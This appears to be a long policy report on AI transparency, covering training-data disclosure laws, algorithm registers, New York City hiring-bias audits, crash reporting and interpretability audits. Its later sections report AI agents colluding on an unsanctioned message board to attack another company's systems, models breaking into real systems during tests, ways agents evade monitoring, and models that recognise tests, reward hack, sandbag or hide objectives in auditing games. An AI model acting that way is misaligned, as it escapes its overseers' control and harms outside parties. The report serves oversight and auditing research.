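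They hope that AI reporting will develop as climate reporting did, from scattered voluntary statements to compulsory, standardised ones. They cite research finding that listed British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after reporting became compulsory. That is encouraging, but a paragraph that acknowledges misalignment, unlike an emissions figure, gives managers no amount to reduce and readers nothing to compare from one year to the next.

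### Three gaps in rules about training data

Shen and colleagues identify three places where rules on AI training data can fail. Their framework is useful because a law can prevent one of these failures and still achieve nothing.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law aims to achieve and what it requires companies to disclose. One aim of AB 2013 is to protect personal information, so developers must state whether their training data contain any. Suppose the nurse in the hiring example wants to know whether the model was trained on a CV she once posted online. She can't learn this from a statement that the data include personal information. She would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a service that lets people check whether a particular document is in the training data.

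More detailed disclosure of training data would expose developers to higher legal costs. Copyright holders have sued several developers, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A company that expects a lawsuit has a strong reason to keep its list of sources vague. In the 2025 transparency index, companies earned 15% of the available points for describing the size, content and availability of their training data, and eight of the thirteen earned none.

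Disclosure rules are hard to enforce fully because companies have to disclose more than anyone can verify. For example, outsiders can't recover a list of training documents from a finished model. A model may have learned from a book without ever repeating a passage from it, so failing to extract the book doesn't prove that the developer left it out of the training data.

An investigator can more easily test whether a developer used the data it listed than whether it listed everything, because finding an omission requires guessing what is missing. Questioning the model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the workers who labelled it received the pay that the developer reported. Shen and colleagues suggest that enforcement may have to start with complaints from workers, consumers or data suppliers who know that a statement is false.

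The impact gap is the failure of a correct disclosure to change what developers do. For example, a developer might accurately state that a model's training data included copyrighted books. Unless an author can find out whether her book was among them, she can't easily demand payment, and the developer has no reason to change its next dataset.

SB 53 is better specified than AB 2013, since a safety framework is at least about the risk that lawmakers want to reduce. Its main weakness is enforcement. Technical progress could make some disclosures easier to check, for example through better tests of whether a model learned from a given text, but only someone with access to a company's records can check its account of who approved a release.

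### Registers of government algorithms

Public bodies also publish registers describing their AI systems. They have no competitors who could copy these systems, but they have still had trouble making the registers complete, which is the most basic requirement.

New York City agencies must report every year on certain algorithmic tools they use, and they supply the entries themselves. In a 2023 audit, the state comptroller found that the city required this reporting but had no rules or guidance on how agencies should use AI, so they had developed their own differing approaches. Readers of the list could learn that an agency had a tool, but they had no citywide standard to judge it against.

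The UK government made its national register compulsory for central departments in February 2024. Departments must explain what each tool does and how people oversee it. By January 2025 the register contained only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which considered progress slow.

A missing entry is hard to interpret because the department may have no tools that qualify, may be late, or may have decided that its software doesn't count as an algorithm.

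Auditors can check a register against records kept for another purpose, such as contracts and payments to software suppliers. This works better than asking agencies whether they have reported everything. If an auditor finds 40 tools in the contracts that should be registered and only 25 of them are on the register, at least 15 entries are missing. This method wouldn't catch software that an agency's own staff wrote, but the agency can't easily influence the result.

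### Changes in conduct and changes on paper

There is good evidence that outside pressure has changed what AI developers write. Companies gave previously unpublished facts to the transparency index and lengthened their safety frameworks before legal deadlines. Google also added a risk named in a European code to its framework.

Evidence that disclosure changed how developers build or release models is much weaker. Wan and colleagues report that the 2024 index led companies to set up internal processes for transparency, but this changed only how they prepare disclosures.

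Sixteen companies promised the Biden administration to protect their model weights from theft. By the end of 2024, eleven of them had published nothing to show that they were keeping the promise. In the 2025 index, which didn't cover exactly the same companies, eight of thirteen described their security measures, some because the researchers had asked. They may have improved their security so that they had something to report, or merely described what they were already doing.

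Scores based on documents can't settle that question. Suppose three developers each publish the statement "we test every model for help with biological weapons before release". The first began testing because of SB 53, the second had already done so for years, and the third tests only some of its models. All three would get the same score, although the law improved only the first developer's conduct and the third is breaking it.

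The usual comparison with organisations outside the law doesn't help much either, because so few companies are large enough to fall under SB 53. New York's later starting date doesn't provide a comparison, because its law covers largely the same companies, and they can't follow one safety process for California and another for New York.

Inspectors could learn more from a company's dated records, which would show when staff ran a test, who saw the result and whether the launch changed. The European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, so it could request these records. Legislatures could also require every developer to report how many releases it had delayed or altered because of a safety test, and how long any delays lasted. A company that reported none for three years might have safe models, but an inspector would know which test results to ask for.

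## What AI outcome reports have shown so far

Safety frameworks and system cards give outsiders little information about what happens once people use a system. Outcome reports should provide more, and enough of them now exist to judge whether they do. Employers in New York City publish bias figures for hiring tools, a federal agency publishes crash reports for self-driving cars, and in 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI models had broken into other companies' computers.

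### How New York City measures bias in hiring

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

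The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. Suppose 200 men and 300 women apply to the hospital in the hiring example, and its software passes 100 of the men and 120 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 makes employers publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

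For tools that give scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If half the men and half the women beat the median, the ratio is 1. But 30% of the men and only 15% of the women could reach the hospital's cut-off of 60. Women would then pass half as often as men, and the published ratio would still be 1.

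The rejected nurse, who suspects her age counted against her, would learn even less, because the audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found industry lobbying helped keep age and disability out of the law.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports a search by 155 Cornell students in autumn 2023 for the audits and notices of 391 employers. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer. They and their professors found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

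Outsiders can't tell whether this apparent widespread noncompliance is real, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A hospital that bases 60% of its decision on the software's score and 40% on an interview would therefore have to publish, while one that reversed those weights would not, even if it ran the same software on the same applicants. Outsiders can't see which weights an employer uses.

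An employer without a published audit might use no such tool, use one that falls outside the law's definition, still be looking for an auditor, or be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied, but could not work out how many failed to comply because they had no way to find out how many the law covered. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

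In Milgrom's model, customers treat silence as bad news. Here, they can't tell an employer that withholds a bad audit from one that has nothing to publish. The employer also has a reason to withhold it, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. In a companion study, audit firms said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that had ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though Wright and colleagues could not determine why.

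At least one employer that uses automated tools elsewhere told the researchers that, because of the law, it had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Whether applicants are better off depends on how fairly its recruiters choose, which the law doesn't require employers to publish.

### What the published audits leave out

The city keeps no public register of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Some employers had posted their new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the earlier figures.

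In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios out of 386 in their smaller, earlier collection. The two results are closer than they seem, because an audit can contain many ratios and a single one below 0.8 puts it in the 53%.

Missing data make even the good ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. Suppose another 100 people applied to the hospital without stating their sex, and all of them were women. If the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 120 out of 400, or 30%, and their impact ratio would be 0.6 instead of 0.8. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.1.

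Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

The audits in 16% of the reports relied on "test data" instead of data from real applicants, which the law allows when an employer has too few records. In at least one case, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results could not show how the tool treats people.

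Auditors may also pool records from different jobs and from several employers that use the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted audits of tools made by the vendor HireVue, and these audits seem to include results from the same underlying analyses. A reader often can't tell how much of an employer's own data is in its audit. Pooling can also hide discrimination, as in this invented example.

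| | Men who passed | Women who passed | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing jobs | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67, for men |
| Management jobs | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67, for women |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1 |

There is good evidence that this happens with real hiring software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4 million applications from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses people through online games. Overall, its models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9. But when positions were examined separately, about one in ten had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of Black candidates' applications. The city's guidance on Local Law 144 does not address the difference between pooled and separate ratios.

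The records cover 2018 to 2022, before the city began enforcing the law, and come from one vendor. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race. Still, this is a much better test than most of the published audits, because the vendor provided its actual recommendations and had no right to edit or veto the findings.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics were recommended for none of them, which is more than chance would predict. No single employer's audit could reveal this problem, because an employer can see that it rejected someone but not that nine others using the same vendor did too.

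### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

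That doesn't mean 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, since one company can have several problems. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm sells these audits, so it would probably gain from stricter enforcement.)

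Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. These intermediaries therefore did much of the regulator's searching. But relying on their lists meant that both reviews missed companies that had published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations and received very few. When state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The Comptroller concluded that the department could investigate without a complaint, although Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give it no such power.

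The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. However, it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had found.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner (Sam Levine), more money and staff, and a data analysis division, and that it has made algorithmic decisions a priority. The city has also ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees.

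Connecticut will require employers to notify applicants about automated tools from October 2027 but, unlike this law, will not require bias audits, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. An earlier proposal would have helped the nurse more than any impact ratio by making employers give the core reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators dropped it.

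### Counting the times a driver took over

Self-driving cars should be easier to measure than hiring tools, because crashes are visible and regulators have long counted them. But California started with a less useful measure, disengagements, which are times when the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. From the mid-2010s, it required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report them. The companies also reported miles driven, so anyone could calculate miles per disengagement and rank the companies.

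Suppose one company drives 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads with 10 disengagements, and another drives 100,000 miles in central San Francisco with 50. The first averages 10,000 miles per disengagement and the second only 2,000, but the second may well have the better car.

Companies also judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. Worse, a company can improve its figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before they take the wheel, which makes testing more dangerous. The measure means little for a car that has no driver to take over.

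### Crash reports without miles

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that happen while an automated system is driving or within 30 seconds afterwards. The agency publishes the reports as a spreadsheet, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A reader would need those details to work out why a car crashed.

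NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so readers cannot calculate crash rates from the spreadsheet. The agency also warns that companies differ in how many crashes they know about, particularly for driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars. A manufacturer whose cars send it data automatically may learn of 95 out of 100 crashes, while a rival that relies on customers to report crashes may learn of 40 out of 150. The rival would then report fewer than half as many crashes despite having had more.

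In June 2025 the agency relaxed its reporting rules. Companies now have five days, rather than one, to report the most serious crashes (Mayer Brown, 2025). They must report minor crashes of self-driving cars only if the property damage reaches a set threshold. If 20 of a company's 100 crashes fall below that threshold, its reported total will drop by a fifth without any improvement in safety.

The reporting duty has also depended on a temporary order. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reported that the order was due to expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA planned to make it permanent. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, NHTSA was accepting comments on the reporting requirements until 25 June 2026.

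Despite these gaps, a false crash report can have consequences for a company. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars that month, and Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million in a 2024 consent order with NHTSA. The company could not easily dispute the evidence from the victim, the emergency services and the car's own video.

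### Comparisons with human drivers

Researchers can calculate a crash rate if a company volunteers its mileage, as Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has done. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) estimated that Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

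The researchers work for Waymo, and their results depend on which human benchmark they use. People often don't report minor crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report many of its own, so comparing reported crashes directly would be unfair to Waymo. Correcting for this requires estimating how many human crashes go unreported.

Insurance claims partly avoid underreporting, since people seeking compensation have a reason to file them. Di Lillo and colleagues compared Waymo's claims with those of human drivers in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), a joint study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Human drivers would have produced about 78 and 26 over the same distance.

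These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars were safer in the places where they drove. They don't cover companies that don't publish their miles, and a company whose cars crash more often than human drivers has little reason to volunteer that data. The same method couldn't be used for hiring, because rejected job applications rarely lead to insurance claims that could be counted.

### Who hears about an AI incident

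Lawmakers have now created reporting duties for AI more generally. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
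3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's because it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring model that discriminated illegally could therefore count in the EU but would not in California. The table compares these duties with the federal rules on crashes.

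| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | State officials; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities |
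| EU AI Act, riskiest general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Federal crash reports | Specified crashes | 5 days for the most serious, monthly for others | NHTSA, and the public with some details removed |

SB 53 exempts individual incident reports from California's public records law. Confidentiality keeps details of security weaknesses from attackers and may encourage developers to report candidly. But it also prevents journalists and researchers from noticing when a developer has left something out of a report.

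All these duties also depend on someone recognising that an incident has happened. A company that discovers a theft of model weights knows there has been an incident, but a hospital could use a discriminatory hiring model for years without anyone noticing a pattern in the rejections.

### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the attack became the first large public test of AI incident disclosure. In August, the independent evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

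SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report this. No one is known to have died or been injured, and nothing published suggests a billion dollars in damage. The agents may have evaded controls, but lawyers could argue over whether that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If OpenAI filed a report with the state, the public can't see it.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. The assessment doesn't cover a separate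 case that UK government testers reported.

Anthropic's conclusion is unfavourable to its own product, which makes it more believable than a favourable one would have been. Outsiders can still check only part of it. The owners of the affected systems can confirm that a break-in happened, but they can't tell whether the model believed it was in a simulation without the developer's records. METR's investigation came closer to an independent check, though an outside group can count agents on a private message board only if the developer lets it see the evidence.

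Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and *The Indian Express* reported in August and September. These disclosures are not a sound basis for ranking the developers. Anthropic counted four incidents, Google's case involved three companies, and OpenAI's single attack involved hundreds of agents, but none of these figures shows how many tests each developer had run. A developer that searches its old records carefully will also find more incidents than one that waits for victims to report them.

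The disclosures led California to sue OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company misled the public and that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

There is also some evidence of changes inside OpenAI. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported that two outside researchers spent three weeks testing how the company monitors its agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards) when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

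That is a change in practice, and it is more specific than lengthening a safety framework. But the attack, the outside testing, the bad publicity and the threat of a lawsuit all came within a few months, so no one can say how much of the change was due to disclosure. METR also hasn't published a second round of tests to show whether the new monitoring works.

### Which conditions AI reports meet

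AI outcome reports only partly match the official records and shared measures behind the water, mining and workplace laws.

| Report | Denominator | Standard measure | Independent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City bias audits | Applicants, though often without their sex or race | An impact ratio, but with different data and pooling | An auditor whom the employer hires |
| California disengagement reports | Test miles | The company judges which takeovers were necessary | Rarely any |
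| Federal crash reports | None required | Common definitions, which changed in 2025 | Often police, other drivers or insurers |
| AI incident reports | None required | Definitions differ between laws | Sometimes a victim or an outside investigator |

Crash reports come closest to the older disclosure schemes. NHTSA, which can order recalls, already reads them. The reports lack only the total miles driven, which are needed to calculate crash rates. NHTSA could fill this gap by requiring every company to report its miles by city and type of road.

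Hiring has a workable measure and an obvious denominator, but the city doesn't know which employers should be reporting. It could require every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants to file a short statement. Employers that think the law doesn't cover them would also file and give their reasons. An inspector could then check the statements against software contracts, and failing to file would itself be a violation. The city would still need to collect figures for each job and include age before the nurse could learn anything from them.

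Outcome reporting is least developed for general-purpose AI. Developers could report how many tests they ran with agents that might reach the internet, how many of those tests they reviewed, and how many incidents they found under a fixed definition. A regulator could then pick some of the unreviewed tests at random and have an outside team read the records.

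## Experiments on looking inside models

Interpretability researchers study a model's computations to try to answer questions that incident counts cannot settle, such as whether the models in Anthropic's 2026 break-ins believed they were in a simulation. Several teams have tested whether these methods help an auditor find a fault that someone planted in a model.

### From a neuron to a claim about behaviour

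A language model contains a great many small units called neurons. As the model reads a text, each neuron produces a single number, its activation. The neuron then adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the running state that later layers use. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the hiring model penalises gaps in a CV. She could proceed in three steps:

1. She finds a neuron that is strongly active on passages about career breaks, and labels it accordingly.
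2. She switches the neuron off, which researchers call ablation, and scores the same CVs again. If the average score of CVs with gaps rises from 52 to 61, the neuron was helping to lower it.
3. She claims that the model rejects qualified nurses because they took time off. To support this, she has to test realistic applications under the hospital's own instructions.

Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. The neuron might respond to career breaks but not affect the score, or it might affect the score only in the short CVs she wrote for the test.

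For years, researchers struggled to find parts of a model that each represented a single concept. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated how well they could interpret the neurons of a small language model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into learned patterns called features, each ideally matching one concept.

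Recent work suggests that researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have a single main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what one counts as "one thing".

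Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic label based on the inputs did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

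For the second step, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a Qwen model (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). The model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a small minority of strong activations. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. A second model, given only the description, could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

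inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same test to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many for each piece of text as the smallest. An auditor of a big model may therefore find each neuron readable and still have far too many to read.

The third step remains the hardest. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If our researcher switches off the career-break neuron and the scores stay the same, she can't conclude that career breaks don't affect them, because other neurons may perform the same function.

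A researcher also has to check that her method doesn't find patterns in everything. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity in its brain that seemed to track the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) describes similar results in AI. Several popular methods have produced plausible explanations of networks that had random weights and had learned nothing. Running the method on an untrained copy of the model is an easy way to catch this problem.

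### Turning activations into sentences

A newer method describes a model's activation (here the whole list of numbers at one point in the text) in English, instead of labelling units one by one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to write the description and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The pair's score measures how close the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

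The researchers tested whether the descriptions were connected to the model's behaviour by editing one. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and changed the rhymes to match. They then converted both versions of the description back into activations and added the difference to the model's state. In about half the attempts, the model dropped the rabbit and usually ended its line with "mouse" or "house".

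The descriptions also contain false statements. One description from the same couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) traces this to the scoring, which checks that a description contains enough to rebuild the activation but doesn't penalise false additions. If the second copy ignores a candidate's age, "a nurse of 54" and "a nurse of 31" will score equally well.

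Better scores don't reliably lead to better audits. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found ways to reduce false claims in the descriptions, but also found that long training could make the descriptions worse at some auditing tasks. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other means.

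### A warning before anyone is harmed

A hospital's outcome report can reveal that a screening model is biased only after the model has rejected people. Examining the model's internals could reveal the bias during testing. This is the best reason to think that interpretability matters more than the other three kinds of transparency, and there are already some examples of problems found this way.

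Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was treating the user as a foreign speaker on very slight evidence. The descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to a batch of faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

The method may also help with models that recognise tests, where Rost argues that publishing more results does not help. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude had recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, the figure was 16%, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. When the researchers rewrote test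 questions to look more realistic, the signs became less common or stayed level. Detecting these signs resembles finding the part of Volkswagen's software that recognised laboratory tests.

Detection can also happen while a model is working. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built detectors for the signal that can run in real time. (The company sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.)

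But a developer that detects a fault doesn't have to fix it. Tobacco companies' own research gave them an early warning too, and smokers gained nothing from it. A developer that finds signs of test recognition could redesign the test, delay the release, mention the finding deep in a long system card, or do nothing. If it expects a court to ask later what it knew, it may choose not to check for such signs at all.

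Even a developer that tries to fix a problem may only hide it. An older forum post, *Transparency Trichotomy*, warns that training a model to do well on an imperfect measure of transparency can make the measure useless. If a company trains its model until the cheating detector stops reacting, the model may have stopped cheating, or it may still be cheating undetected. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge seem to run into a similar problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined open models that developers of "unlearning" methods had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

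That last result also supports interpretability, because it let outsiders check whether a repair was real. The value of the early warning depends on who receives it. If developers had to tell a regulator about specified internal findings before release, someone else would have a chance to act on them.

### What auditors found with different kinds of access

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game, in which teams search a model for a fault without knowing what it is. The researchers had trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, such as higher scores for chocolate in recipes and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues,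 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the hidden objective.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this success owed a lot to the training data. They repeated the search with AI agents as auditors. Without the training data, agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the hidden objective in 12 to 15% of attempts, and agents with other tools found it in under 3%. Agents that could search the early training documents did better. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once, and the descriptions gave them no further advantage. Agents did worse when they also had data from later stages of training, because they mostly searched that data instead.

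In a broader comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every investigation. With an ordinary chat interface, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised that to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI model to write many fragments of text, which the model under investigation continued outside the usual chat format.

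Tools that read or altered activations gave mixed results. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training in concealment, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to report faults they didn't have. The agent using it spent time on these false leads and found the real behaviour in only 22.3% of attempts.

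These results don't show that an ordinary customer's access is enough. Commercial chat services generally don't let customers remove the chat format or write part of the model's reply. The three most successful tools each did one of these things or made the model write the user's next message. An auditor could have this kind of access without seeing the weights.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, or performing below their real ability in tests. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the auditors. A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models using prompts, transcripts and probes (simple detectors trained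 on activations).

The blue team classified one of five models correctly. A regulator that relied on this audit would have blocked three sound models and cleared one that was hiding its abilities. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It classified two out of five correctly, still slightly worse than the expected result from tossing a coin.

Permission to train the models was useful, though, because training on a single worked example of a test question brought the sandbagging models up to their full performance. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove deception. That may not matter to a regulator that mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be, since it can use the higher score without knowing what caused the increase.

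Auditors can catch a blatant fault without access to a model's internals. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but did not teach them to hide it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit of these three models and two harmless ones. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then read a selection and identified all five models correctly within two hours.

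| Study | Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | A researcher with an automated auditor | Behaviour only | 5 of 5 models correct |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | A team of 3 or 4 people | Behaviour and activations | 1 of 5 models correct |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same team | Permission to train the models | 2 of 5 models correct |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | Chat only | 35.5% of attempts |
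| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | Chat and the best outside tool | 58.0% of attempts |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | AI agent | Other tools, no training data | Under 3% of attempts |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | AI agent | Descriptions of activations, no training data | 12 to 15% of attempts |

The targets differed too much to compare rows from different studies. Within studies, internal access helped most when the auditor was looking for a motive the model never stated. Otherwise, it rarely beat a good set of prompts. Planted faults are also imperfect substitutes for real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think theirs may be easier to find than faults that emerge gradually in training. The red team in the sandbagging game, meanwhile, was trying to win, as a dishonest developer would but an ordinary one would not.

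### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Developers often explain a system's outputs to its users as well as to auditors, assuming that a recruiter who sees the reason for a score will notice when the reason is bad. Older experiments gave little support to this assumption. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better, but were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether or not the advice was right.

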